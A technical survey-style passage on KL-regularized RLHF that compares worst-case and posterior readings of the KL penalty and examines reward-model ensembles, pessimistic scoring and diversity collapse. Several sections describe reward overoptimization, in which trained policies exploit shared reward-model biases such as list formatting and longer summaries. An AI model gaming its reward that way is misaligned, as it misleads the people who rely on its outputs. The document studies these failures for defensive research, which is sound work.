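In the three-output example, the tilted policy raises C from 1 percent of outputs to about 15 percent. With β = 1, the worst-case change β log(π*/π0) is −0.297 for A, 0.703 for B and 2.703 for C. The adversary subtracts these amounts from the original rewards of 0, 1 and 3, which leaves each output with a reward of 0.297.

The limit forces the adversary to raise A's reward. When Δ is zero everywhere, the average of exp(Δ/β) is already 1, so the original reward lies on the edge of the robust set and the adversary can cut one reward only by raising another. Even with unlimited increases elsewhere, the adversary can cut an output's reward by at most β log(1/π0), which is 0.105 for A, 2.41 for B and 4.61 for C.

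This pattern is the best argument for the worst-case reading. If a reward model learned from comparisons of text generated by π0 or a similar model, its scores should be most reliable for common outputs and least reliable for rare ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly justified the penalty as a way to stay near the reward model's training data. The robust set quantifies this reliability for each output.

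The worst-case reading also answers an objection from the Bayesian side. Korbak and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning gives no reason to train on the policy-dependent reward r + β(log π0 − log π). That reward is r minus the worst-case change, so someone who wants to maximize reward but distrusts the reward model has a reason to use it. It depends on the policy because the adversary chooses the change after seeing the policy.

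The guarantee sets a floor under the tilted policy's expected reward, but that policy can still do worse than the reference policy. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.3. This reward is inside the robust set, and the tilted policy earns 0.344 under it, above the floor of 0.297. The reference policy would have earned 0.474. The limit on the adversary implies that every reward in the set gives the reference policy at least as high an average as the original reward does.

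### Why the worst-case reward is flat

After the adversary changes the rewards, all three outputs in the example have a reward of 0.297. The rewards would end up equal whatever their original values, because at the optimum log(π*/π0) equals r/β − log Z, which makes the worst-case change r − β log Z. Subtracting this from r leaves β log Z, the certainty equivalent, for every output.

Ortega and Lee (2014) proved this for single decisions in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, and recognised it as a standard property of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by switching alone. A player who mixes several moves at equilibrium must be indifferent among them, because otherwise the player would do better by dropping the worse ones. Here the policy mixes A, B and C, so the adversary's reward must be the same for all three.

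The choice of policy matters even when the worst-case reward is the same for every output, because the adversary responds to the policy. If the adversary had to commit to that reward first, the policy could answer anything. Against a policy that always answers C, the adversary cuts C's reward by 4.605, to −1.605. Against the reference policy π0, the most damaging choice is to leave the reward alone, and the policy earns its usual 0.120. These are the objective values calculated earlier for the two policies. At π0 the worst-case reward is still 0, 1 and 3, so the policy can improve its worst case by moving some probability toward C. Once the worst-case reward is equal across outputs, shifting probability no longer improves the worst case.

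The flat reward is better understood as the point where further hedging stops improving the worst case than as a forecast of how reward models fail. A flat reward would mean that every difference the reward model found between outputs was spurious, and an engineer who believed that would not train on the reward at all. The tilted policy has an expected reward of 0.630 if the training reward is right and 0.297 in the worst case, and no other policy has a higher worst case.

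Brekelmans and colleagues note that a policy is robust to a cut in the reward for an output that it makes more likely than π0 does. For tasks with several steps, they show that the worst-case change in an action's reward equals the action's advantage, which is how much more reward the agent expects from taking that action than from its current state overall. The adversary therefore cuts the reward most for the actions with the largest advantage.

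### An older adversary, who picks the probabilities

Control engineers and economists were using imaginary adversaries before anyone fine-tuned a language model. The decision-maker in Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2006), *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, has an approximate model of how events unfold and fears that the truth is a perturbation of it. Relative entropy, another name for KL divergence, limits the perturbation. In one version, known as multiplier preferences, the decision-maker with model p values a payoff u at

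min_q { E_q[u] + θ·KL(q‖p) } = −θ log E_p[exp(−u/θ)]

The adversary replaces p with a less favourable distribution q and incurs a penalty of θ for each nat of distortion. QuantEcon's lecture *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* describes the decision-maker as deliberately tilting the probabilities against himself.

In fine-tuning, the policy picks the probabilities and the adversary picks the payoffs. This differs from economics, where the payoffs are fixed and the adversary picks the probabilities. The KL term restrains whichever one picks the probabilities, which is the policy in fine-tuning and the adversary in economics.

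The two calculations give values on opposite sides of the average. Suppose someone receives one draw from π0 and is paid 0 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. The average payment is 0.12. Under multiplier preferences with θ = 1, the draw is worth only 0.069, because the adversary makes A even more likely. The certainty equivalent in fine-tuning is 0.297, because the policy can make A less likely. Ortega and Lee point out that the formula for the certainty equivalent covers both cases, because a negative β gives a value between the minimum reward and the average.

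So 0.297 is an optimistic value for a draw from π0 and a pessimistic value for a draw from π*, which would earn 0.630 if the reward were right. The worst-case reading relies on the second comparison, so the economists' theory supports it less than the shared vocabulary suggests. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, treat their entropy penalties as special cases of variational preferences, which decision theorists have derived from axioms. But those axioms describe a person who knows what outcomes are worth and doubts how likely they are, whereas an engineer with a faulty reward model knows how likely the outcomes are and doubts what they are worth.

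### How the adversary reached reinforcement learning

Ortega and Lee switched from probabilities to payoffs in their study of bounded rationality, where the KL term represents the computation needed to turn a prior policy into a better one. They used duality to show that an agent with this limit acts as if it were playing against an adversary who can reduce the payoffs of its choices. They concluded that randomizing protects the agent, since an adversary can do great damage to a policy that always makes the same choice.

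Three papers in 2021 extended the idea to tasks with many steps. The most general, *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021), covers every concave objective, including pure exploration and imitating an expert. It proves that the best policy for each objective is also an ordinary reward-maximizing policy for some worst-case reward.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, studied the bonus for randomness that replaces the KL penalty when the reference policy is uniform. On four simulated control tasks, they scored trained policies by the worst reward in the robust set, and only the policies trained with the bonus did well. This result is close to circular because the worst-case reward is r − log π, and its average under π is the objective those policies were trained on. The test mainly shows that the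 training algorithm worked.

Their other experiments are more informative because the disturbances did not come from the formula. In one, a simulated robot learned to insert a peg into a hole, and a search procedure then moved the hole to the worst place within a given distance. Policies trained with and without the bonus both coped with small shifts. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the policy trained with the bonus still succeeded, because it had learned many routes to the hole instead of one. This is evidence that randomness can protect a policy against changes in its surroundings, but the experiment did not test mistakes in the reward.

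Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, worked in the opposite direction, choosing a set of possible rewards first and deriving the penalty from it. If the true rewards can differ from the estimates by any vector of length up to α, the matching penalty is α times the length of the policy's probability vector. They wanted to compute worst-case values faster. On a small grid world with possible errors in both the rewards and the environment's dynamics, finding a policy's worst-case value took 54.8 seconds by direct optimization and 0.02 seconds by the equivalent penalized calculation. They also found that a penalty on the policy alone protects only against errors in the reward. Protecting against errors in the dynamics requires a second penalty, which depends on the agent's estimates of future reward.

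Derman and colleagues give a different robust set for the KL penalty, in which the adversary can cut each output's reward by at most β log(π/π0), regardless of its cuts to other outputs. For the tilted policy in the example, this set contains every reward function that gives each output at least 0.297. The resulting guarantee is true but uninformative, because any policy earns at least 0.297 under those reward functions.

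The set in Brekelmans and colleagues is larger than this one and contains it. It includes the earlier case in which C was worth −0.3, where the guarantee is nontrivial. It also depends only on π0 and β, so the adversary's options stay the same whatever the policy does. Yet both sets produce the same objective and the same worst case, so a penalty does not determine a unique set of errors that it protects against.

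Few works connect robustness and regularization in reinforcement learning. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), a later version of the work by Derman and colleagues, lists only four others. In statistical learning theory, though, the connection is well established.

### Whether a stronger penalty protects more

Eysenbach and Levine show in an appendix that raising the weight on randomness shrinks the set of reward errors the policy is robust to. They call this result somewhat surprising, and it is the reverse of what we would expect if the penalty is protection. In their experiments, though, a larger weight did help with changes in the environment's dynamics. When they knocked a puck off course partway through a task, only the policy trained with the largest weight could handle the bigger disturbances.

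Brekelmans and colleagues trace the surprise to a missing constant. A bonus for randomness equals a KL penalty toward a uniform policy plus β log n, where n is the number of possible outputs. The constant doesn't change which policy is best, but it does shift the robust set. In one of Eysenbach and Levine's examples, two actions are worth 2 and 1. With a weight of 1 on randomness, the objective reaches log(e² + e), or 2.313. This supposed worst case is higher than the best available reward because the adversary in this version can only raise rewards. A larger weight forces the adversary to raise them further, so the set shrinks. Subtracting the constant, here log 2, gives 1.620, a sensible figure between the average and maximum rewards. Without the constant, the set includes the original reward and grows as the penalty gets stronger.

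This settles the technical dispute in favour of Brekelmans and colleagues, since a robust set that excludes the original reward is hard to make sense of. But a larger set doesn't necessarily give better protection, because the floor falls as the set grows, as the table shows for the three-output example.

| β | Probability of C under π* | Guaranteed reward | Worst-case cut to A, B and C | Largest cut to C that the set allows |
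|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | 2.539 | −2.539, −1.539, 0.461 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.297 | −0.297, 0.703, 2.703 | 4.61 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.129 | −0.129, 0.871, 2.871 | 46.1 |

At β = 0.1, the policy almost always answers C and has a high guarantee, but the guarantee only covers rewards that overrate C by less than half a point. At β = 10, the guarantee covers very large errors but is barely above the 0.120 that the reference policy earns without training.

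The guarantee is trivial at both extremes of β. As β grows without limit, the policy becomes π0 and the robust set becomes every reward under which π0 earns at least 0.120 on average. The guarantee that π0 earns at least 0.120 then only restates the condition for being in the set. As β approaches zero, the policy always answers C and the adversary can no longer cut any reward, so the guarantee that C is worth at least 3 also restates what was assumed. Only intermediate values of β give real protection, and the theory does not determine which one to use. Eysenbach and Levine similarly warn that a policy robust to everything must often do nothing.

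Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the trade-off in a grid world, where an agent earns 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step into water. They trained the agent with three penalty strengths and calculated the worst-case reward change for every move in every square. Just left of the goal, the adversary cuts the reward for stepping right, onto the goal, and raises the reward for stepping up or down toward the water. Under the strongest penalty, these changes are large and the agent moves quite randomly. Under the weakest, they are small and the agent heads almost straight for the goal. In every square, the altered values of the available moves are equal, as the indifference condition requires.

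The experiment shows the adversary's changes to the reward and confirms the algebra. It does not test the worst-case reading, because those changes are computed from the trained policy with the formula β log(π/π0). A test would need reward errors from another source, such as a reward model's actual mistakes.

### The charge that the duality is too cheap

Husain and colleagues prove that every concave objective has a worst-case reward, so finding one for the KL penalty is not evidence that the penalty suits the errors reward models make. Ortega and Lee list adversaries for several other penalties, including the one investors use to balance a portfolio's expected return against its variance. Even a silly penalty has an adversary. Suppose an engineer penalizes a policy by the squared difference between its probability of answering C and one half. By duality, the policy trained with this penalty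 also protects against an adversary that changes only the reward for C.

Different penalties can also imply different worst-case rewards in the same situation. Brekelmans and colleagues work through a choice between two actions with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, where the reference policy picks each half the time. With a penalty of strength 0.1 based on squared differences from the reference policy, the best policy always picks the first action, and the worst-case rewards are 1.05 and 0.95. With a KL penalty of the same strength, the best policy picks the first action about 95 percent of the time, and the worst-case reward is 1.036 for both actions. An engineer can't tell from the two actions which adversary is realistic.

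The simplest kind of error can also fall outside the set. In the earlier case where C's spurious reward was the only error, the average of exp(Δ/β) was 1.191, above the limit. The tilted policy then earns 0.182, less than the floor of 0.297 that would hold for errors inside the set. The general inequality still applies, but gives a lower floor of 0.122. How much damage such errors do under stronger optimization is a separate question from whether the duality is sound.

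The posterior reading is open to a parallel objection. If a policy π gives some probability to everything π0 can produce, then the reward r = β log(π/π0) makes the tilted policy equal to π. Any such policy is therefore a "posterior" for some reward, however it was produced. Ortega and Lee remark that one can always engineer an objective that a given policy optimizes. Eysenbach and Levine use the same method for the robust reading. For any collection of rewards, they take the policy that does best in the worst case and use its log-probabilities as the training reward. Training with the randomness bonus then recovers that policy. They admit that finding this "magical" reward requires solving the robust problem first.

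Both charges can be answered by specifying something before looking at the trained policy. For the posterior reading, that is the likelihood, which an automatic check supplies but a learned reward model mostly does not.

The worst-case reading depends on which set of reward errors the policy is protected against. Derman and colleagues criticize earlier work for treating robustness as a side effect of regularization, and they start from the errors instead. An engineer who did the same and arrived at the limit E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1 would have a real argument for the KL penalty at that β. People can at least investigate this limit, because it is an average over the reference policy's outputs. They could sample outputs before any fine-tuning, have careful judges score them, and compare those scores with the reward model's.

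The check is difficult because rare outputs can decide its result. In the example, the limit is exceeded only because of C, but a sample of 100 outputs from π0 would contain no C 37 percent of the time. The check is feasible for common or small errors, but it is weakest for rare, large errors, where it is most needed.

Economists use another test, which the statistician I. J. Good recommended in 1952. They work out the worst case and ask whether it is plausible. In fine-tuning, the worst-case reward at the optimum is the same for every answer, whatever the value of β, so its shape cannot help anyone choose between penalty strengths, but its level can. At β = 0.1, the engineer is guarding mainly against the possibility that A, the usual answer, deserves 2.5 points more than it got. At β = 10, the main danger is that C deserves nearly 2.9 points less than it got. Someone who worries that the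 reward model overrates flattery is worried about this second case, and so has a reason to prefer the stronger penalty.

Even then, the robust set reflects only part of what the engineer may know. Its limit weights each output only by its probability under π0. Two outputs that π0 produces equally often are therefore subject to the same limit, even if a proof checker has verified the reward of one and the other's reward is only the reward model's estimate.

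## Where the readings disagree about an uncertain reward model

An engineer can record the difference between a verified reward and a guess by giving each output a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single number. The distribution usually comes from an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ only in details such as their random starting points. The reward is uncertain where their scores differ. The fine-tuning objective still needs one number per output, so the engineer must choose how to collapse the distribution. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that the posterior and worst-case readings collapse it in opposite directions.

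### Opposite corrections for the same doubt

In the posterior reading, the doubt goes inside the likelihood. An output with reward r counts as optimal with probability exp(r/β), so an output with an uncertain reward counts as optimal with probability E[exp(r/β)], where the average runs over the rewards that this one output might have. The fixed reward that would have the same effect on the policy is

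r_opt = β log E[exp(r/β)]

In the worst-case reading, an adversary replaces the believed distribution p with a less favourable distribution q and pays β for each nat of divergence between them:

r_rob = min_q { E_q[r] + β·KL(q‖p) } = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

Economists' multiplier preferences have exactly this form. They fit fine-tuning better here than with a fixed reward, because the engineer's doubt about payoffs is now a probability distribution.

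If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the two scores are μ + σ²/(2β) and μ − σ²/(2β). Uncertainty about the reward therefore raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount.

Suppose we score two new outputs, A and B, with β = 0.1. A has a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while B has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Under the posterior reading, A ranks higher, with a score of 2.25 to B's 0.85. The ranking reverses under the worst-case reading, where A scores −0.25 and B scores 0.75.

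Both scores rest on rather extreme beliefs about A. Conditioning on A being optimal raises its expected reward from 1 to 3.5, five standard deviations above the mean. The adversary lowers it to −1.5, five standard deviations below the mean, and incurs a penalty of 1.25. These shifts are large because β is small. At any β above 0.6, A ranks first even under the worst-case score.

### Whether the optimistic score is the Bayesian one

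Hahami and colleagues call the optimistic score the Bayes-optimal use of an uncertain reward under the control-as-inference likelihood. A great deal hangs on that last qualification. Consider a Bayesian who simply wants high reward and little divergence, and who doesn't know the reward. This person averages the objective over the possible rewards. The reward enters the objective linearly and the penalty does not contain it, so the average is

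E_π[μ] − β·KL(π‖π0)

and σ has dropped out. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove the main step: a policy's expected reward depends on a distribution over reward functions only through its mean. So there is a third rule, which scores each output by μ. The table compares the three at β = 0.1, for a reference policy that produces A and B equally often and nothing else.

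| Rule | Score | Answer A | Answer B | Share of A under the tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward as likelihood | μ + σ²/2β | 2.25 | 0.85 | above 0.999 |
| Expected reward | μ | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Adversary | μ − σ²/2β | −0.25 | 0.75 | below 0.001 |

The optimism therefore comes from treating the reward as a log-likelihood, not from being Bayesian about it. Sometimes that treatment is correct. Suppose β = 1, r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, and two equally credible classifiers put that probability at 0.9 and 0.1. The likelihood rule takes the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities, 0.50. The expected-reward rule amounts to taking their geometric mean, 0.30, and the adversary's rule their harmonic mean, 0.18. Only the arithmetic mean is the probability that the text is inoffensive, so it is the right figure for conditioning on that event. In this case the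 likelihood rule is not optimistic, and averaging the rewards would be a mistake.

A learned reward model supplies no such event, and normally distributed rewards have no upper bound, which rules out the optimality variable. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the likelihood interpretation is then informal. The flaw that made the literal posterior overvalue a lottery ticket remains. An uncertain reward is also a lottery, but one that has already been drawn and whose result nobody has seen.

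A Bayesian need not prefer A. The rule is to use the mean of the Bayesian's beliefs, which may differ from the average score of an ensemble. Suppose the 1 and the 0.8 are raw estimates with those standard deviations as their noise, and the engineer believed beforehand that rewards centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Bayes's rule then lowers A's noisy estimate to 0.50 and B's more precise one only to 0.77. The Bayesian therefore prefers B without assuming an adversary, and the correction does not depend on β.

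### One symbol for two strengths

The worst-case score uses the same β for two penalties, one on the policy for moving away from π0 and one on the adversary for moving away from the engineer's beliefs about the reward. Hahami and colleagues say the two coefficients have distinct roles and need not be equal, but equate them for simplicity. In the optimistic derivation, by contrast, the likelihood has to use the policy's β to reproduce the tilted policy.

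If the adversary's penalty has its own coefficient θ, the pessimistic score is μ − σ²/(2θ). With θ at 1 and β still at 0.1, A scores 0.875 and B scores 0.795, so A ranks above B again. The readings still disagree about the sign of the variance term, but the reversal in the example depends on setting θ equal to β.

An engineer who distrusts the reward model would normally raise β, but with the two strengths tied, raising β also weakens the adversary and shrinks the deduction for uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues present the tied value as a principled default that removes a setting engineers would otherwise have to tune. It does remove the setting, but the argument for that particular value is convenience. Their work is theoretical and they train no models, so they have no evidence that the default works.

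### What reward ensembles have done in practice

Engineers were scoring outputs pessimistically before anyone derived these formulas. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared combining an ensemble's scores by their mean, their minimum, and their mean minus a multiple of their variance. Hahami and colleagues recover all three from the pessimistic formula. It approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β approaches zero. When the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance.

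Coste and colleagues had a large reward model label pairs of answers in place of human judges, then flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained five small reward models on these pairs with different random seeds. In best-of-n sampling, where a model writes many answers (here up to 12,500 per prompt) and keeps the one with the highest score, the ensembles beat single reward models by up to about 75 percent. Scoring by the mean eventually led to over-optimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true one falls, but scoring by the minimum or with the variance penalty did not.

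The ensembles worked less well under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic scores reduced over-optimization but did not stop it. Adding a penalty of β = 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 0.2, twenty times as large, and quality fell.

These runs also give a rough check on the tied value, which would multiply the variance by 50 at β = 0.01. In best-of-n sampling, Coste and colleagues found that a multiple of 0.5 worked best. The comparison is loose because best-of-n has no β of its own, but a hundredfold difference is hard to attribute to that alone.

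In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) got a less encouraging result with human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times into a reward model. This let them build ensembles from reward models that shared their pretraining or from ones that didn't. On a summarization task, summaries picked by a single reward model of the largest size beat the reference policy's 85.3 percent of the time. Averaging five that shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3 percent, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90 percent.

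The mean usually performed best or close to it here, and the minimum did worse overall. The results probably differ from those of Coste and colleagues because the reward models made different kinds of errors. Randomly flipped labels produce mistakes that vary from one reward model to the next, and a pessimistic score is good at catching these. Human data also contains patterns that every model learns in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues found that about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in their data used a list format. After fine-tuning against the whole ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. In another task, summaries doubled in length, and in both cases every reward model in the ensemble scored the changed outputs highly.

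Taking the minimum is also a problem because each reward model's zero point is arbitrary. If the members of an ensemble use different zero points for a prompt, the lowest of their scores is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a term to the training of each reward model that pulls the scores of each compared pair toward zero. The problem also affects σ, since part of the spread in an output's score may come from different zero points.

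No way of combining judges' scores can reveal an error that all the judges share, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If an output's true quality were lower by some amount and every judge's error were higher by the same amount, every score would stay the same, and so would every disagreement between judges. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) concludes that when the members of an ensemble share a bias, enlarging the ensemble makes the trained policy converge to the one that is optimal for the biased reward.

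This is worse for the pessimistic score than for the mean. Answer B had a small σ, and the adversary's rule favoured it over A by a factor of about 22,000. If B's σ is small because the reward models all overrate lists, the rule gives nearly all the probability to the answer with the undetected error.

Afrin and Shihab also tested six ways of combining or selecting judges on grade-school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and an ensemble of five judges chose among them. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer to 12 problems, while the minimum and the variance penalty each gave 13. The test was unlikely to show a large difference, because only 3 percent of the model's answers were right and most problems had no correct answer to choose. Still, the results give no reason to prefer pessimism to a plain average.

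Wang and colleagues ran a larger comparison. They fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter model with five random seeds and tracked its quality with a separate reward model that was not used in the policy updates. For each method, they report the largest improvement over the starting model. An ensemble scored by its mean reached 0.94, and one with a variance penalty reached 1.00. Ordinary training with a single reward model reached 1.27 with GRPO and 1.20 with PPO, another standard algorithm. The ensembles' members were smaller than the single reward model, so these results don't show that ensembles are harmful. The comparison between the two ensembles is fairer, and it slightly favors the variance penalty. All these runs set the KL penalty to zero, so they test pessimism by itself.

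Anyone using σ must also estimate it. Hahami and colleagues note that with five ensemble members, the variance estimate typically has an error of about 71 percent. For answer A, that means an error of 0.88 in the deduction, almost as large as the gap of 1.00 between A and B. They still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, because the exact formula needs details of the distribution that can't be learned from a few scores. But the variance formula can deduct too much. If eight of ten reward models score an output 1 and two score it −1, the exact pessimistic score at β = 0.1 is −0.84, while the variance formula gives −2.60, lower than any of the ten scores.

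*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of estimating the uncertainty and concludes that the reward model's size and starting model matter most. Most earlier work started from general-purpose pretrained models and would have done better with ones already tuned for reward modelling. So an output's σ may reflect the choice of starting model as much as how little is known about the output. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which applies a pessimistic score to best-of-n sampling, states that the method needs an uncertainty estimate that is small for typical outputs and large for unusual ones.

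### Adding an adversary to the penalty

Researchers keep adding a second safeguard against reward error, though it ought to be redundant if the KL penalty already protects against a worst-case reward. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) reports that by 2024 several groups were subtracting an ensemble's variance from the reward on top of the usual KL penalty. More recent methods borrow from distributionally robust optimization, in which a decision-maker prepares for the worst probability distribution within some distance of the expected one.

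Some of these adversaries change something other than the reward. In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2026) address models that learn from one group of people and then serve another. Their adversary changes the mix of preference data, within a limit on one of three distance measures, while each update still keeps the policy near its previous version. They report better results than earlier robust and non-robust methods when the mix of preferences changes after training.

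Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, divide each response into up to eight segments, cutting where the model's next-token predictions were uncertain. Their adversary puts more weight on the segments with the highest training loss, and the KL penalty toward the reference policy stays in the reward. Adding the adversary raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on a set of competition mathematics problems and by up to 2.7 points on a coding benchmark. The coding result is less impressive because simple imitation of example answers produced the same gain.

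These two methods are compatible with the worst-case reading, because the robust set does not account for new users or unfamiliar prompts. A method that handles those better does not show that the penalty has failed.

Wang and colleagues do target errors in the reward, and they criticize the KL penalty more bluntly. They call it a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage by limiting how far the policy can move but doesn't correct the faulty reward. They replace it with an adversary that can change the rewards for each prompt by a fixed total amount. The policy they trained to maximize its worst-case reward against this adversary reached a quality of only 0.79, the lowest in their comparison. They attribute this to the objective, which penalizes the policy for concentrating on any one response, however highly the reward model ranks it.

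Wang and colleagues did better by minimizing worst-case regret, the gap between the policy and the best policy for the same altered reward. This adds a bonus to responses with high reward and low probability, so that the policy does not miss good responses. The best version, which also makes the adversary stronger as the policy moves away from π0, reached 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.17 for a simpler version. They justify strengthening the adversary with the change-of-measure inequality, which also underlies the KL penalty. They chose the best version's settings with a search that used the stronger reward model's scores, so some of its lead may come from tuning. Even so, the result counts against the idea that more pessimism is always safer, since the pessimistic objective scored lowest and an objective that adds bonuses scored highest with the same adversary budget.

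The penalty can also do harm when the reward is an automatic check. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies checks that accept some bad answers as well as good ones. In one setting, training without a penalty made bad answers rarer among those the check accepted. Raising β to 0.3 undid this and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference policy's mixture of accepted answers, which is the target in the posterior reading. The penalty helps only if that mixture is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

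The experiments by Coste and colleagues remain the most direct evidence on how the two protections combine for learned rewards. Neither a pessimistic ensemble nor a small penalty gave enough protection by itself, but the two together did. This makes sense because the penalty treats equally common outputs alike, however doubtful their rewards, while the ensemble can distinguish between them. The ensemble misses errors that its members share, but the penalty limits the effect of those errors without having to detect them.

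How tightly the KL penalty limits the effect of errors shared across the ensemble depends on how common the overrated answers are under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy uses a list in 8 percent of its answers, the rate Eisenstein and colleagues found in their data, and lists are no better or worse than prose. To reach 50 percent, the tilted policy has to multiply the odds of a list by 11.5. It will do so if every reward model in the ensemble overrates lists by 0.024 at β = 0.01, or by 0.49 at β = 0.2.

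## Whether trained models sample from the posterior

That arithmetic describes the tilted policy π*, which training may not reach. The posterior reading predicts a trained model's behavior only if its policy π is close to π*. The most useful evidence comes from diversity collapse, a common side effect of reinforcement learning in which the model becomes more accurate but less varied. This may happen either because π* puts nearly all its probability on a few outputs, in which case the collapsed model behaves as the posterior reading predicts, or because π* is varied and training fails to reach it.

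### How concentrated the target is

As noted earlier, tilting changes the odds between two outputs according to the gap in their rewards, because Z cancels:

π*(x1)/π*(x2) = π0(x1)/π0(x2) · exp((r(x1) − r(x2))/β)

Suppose π0 produces two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.01, the tilted policy produces the higher-scoring answer exp(10), or about 22,000, times as often as the other. If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 at every β, so the two answers keep the odds they had under π0.

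GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue from this formula that collapse is often the correct solution to the problem engineers set. With a learned reward and a weak penalty, the top-scoring output gets most of the probability. An automatic check gives all correct answers the same reward, so a correct answer that π0 rarely gives stays rare relative to the others, and lowering β doesn't change that.

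When the rarer of two outputs has the higher reward, β determines which is more likely. They are equally likely when β equals the gap in their rewards divided by the gap in their log-probabilities under π0. For A and C in the three-output example, that is 3/log 90, or 0.67. GX-Chen and colleagues predicted that the more likely output would change at β = 0.132 in a toy problem with 100 possible outputs, and in the trained policy it changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

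Korbak and colleagues attributed collapse to maximizing reward alone and presented the penalty as a way to prevent it. The formula shows that the penalty prevents collapse only if it is strong enough. This doesn't refute the posterior reading, since a posterior can be sharp, but it means that preserving variety is not a general argument for the penalty.

GX-Chen and colleagues' language-model experiment fits their explanation less well than the toy problem does. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model favored. But because the rewards were equal, the tilted policy keeps the starting model's odds between 1 and 2, so it would give a single answer only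 if the starting model nearly always did. They do not report those odds. The runs that settled on 2 must have missed the tilted policy, which favors 1 at every β.

Two features of training could explain this. First, a small KL penalty does little to stop the policy from losing a valid answer. If 60 percent of the starting model's valid answers were 1, a policy that always answered 1 would have a KL divergence of log(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, from the target. At β = 0.001, that lowers the objective by only 0.0005, which is easy to miss in noisy samples. Second, the ordinary gradient favors common answers. If each output has its own adjustable score, the gradient for that score is π(x) times the amount by which r(x) exceeds the average reward. Suppose two correct answers with reward 1 have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and a wrong answer with reward 0 has probability 0.1. The gradients for the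 correct answers are 0.06 and 0.03, so the more common one becomes even more likely relative to the other, although both earn the same reward.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy changes the target. They set a threshold for acceptable answers and give each acceptable answer x an adjusted reward of

r(z) + β·(log π0(z) − log π0(x))

where z is the acceptable answer most likely under π0. The bonus cancels the reference odds, so every acceptable answer has the same probability under the new target. On the 1-or-2 task, many runs then split their answers nearly evenly.

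The gains were smaller on creative questions. In ten attempts, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave 4.01 distinct kinds of answer before training, and 3.96 or 3.88 after training with two ordinary algorithms. The adjusted reward gave 4.14, or 4.62 with a different form of penalty. With standard errors of about 0.25, ordinary training did not clearly reduce variety by this measure, and only the 4.62 result stands out. The adjusted reward also discards the reference policy's information about which acceptable answers should be common, which matters under the posterior reading.

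### Claims that the penalty prevents collapse

Other researchers say that the penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof, but it shows only that every output keeps a nonzero probability, and a probability of 10^-43 would meet that condition.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes a better argument. It studies training without answer keys, where the model earns reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers and could therefore raise its reward by always giving the same answer, right or wrong. To keep the model from learning this directly, the paper leaves the answer itself out of the update. It then argues that collapsing the reasoning would incur a large KL penalty, because the penalty grows with the length of the text.

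This is right about word-for-word repetition. If a 1,000-token text has an average negative log-probability of 0.3 nats per token under π0, a policy that always writes it has a KL divergence of 300 nats from π0, which is a penalty of 0.3 reward at β = 0.001. The penalty for always using one method is much smaller. If π0 uses a method 10 percent of the time, a policy that uses only that method, with all its usual variations in wording, has a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats. At β = 0.001 that is a penalty of 0.0023 reward, however long the answers are. The penalty can therefore keep a model's wording varied even as the model settles on one method.

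Reversing the penalty's direction does not remove the problem, although KL(π0‖π) might seem better at preserving variety because it is large when π almost never produces something that π0 often produces. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum under this penalty is β·π0/(Λ − r), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-output example at β = 1, this policy gives C a probability of 66 percent, compared with 15 percent under the usual penalty.

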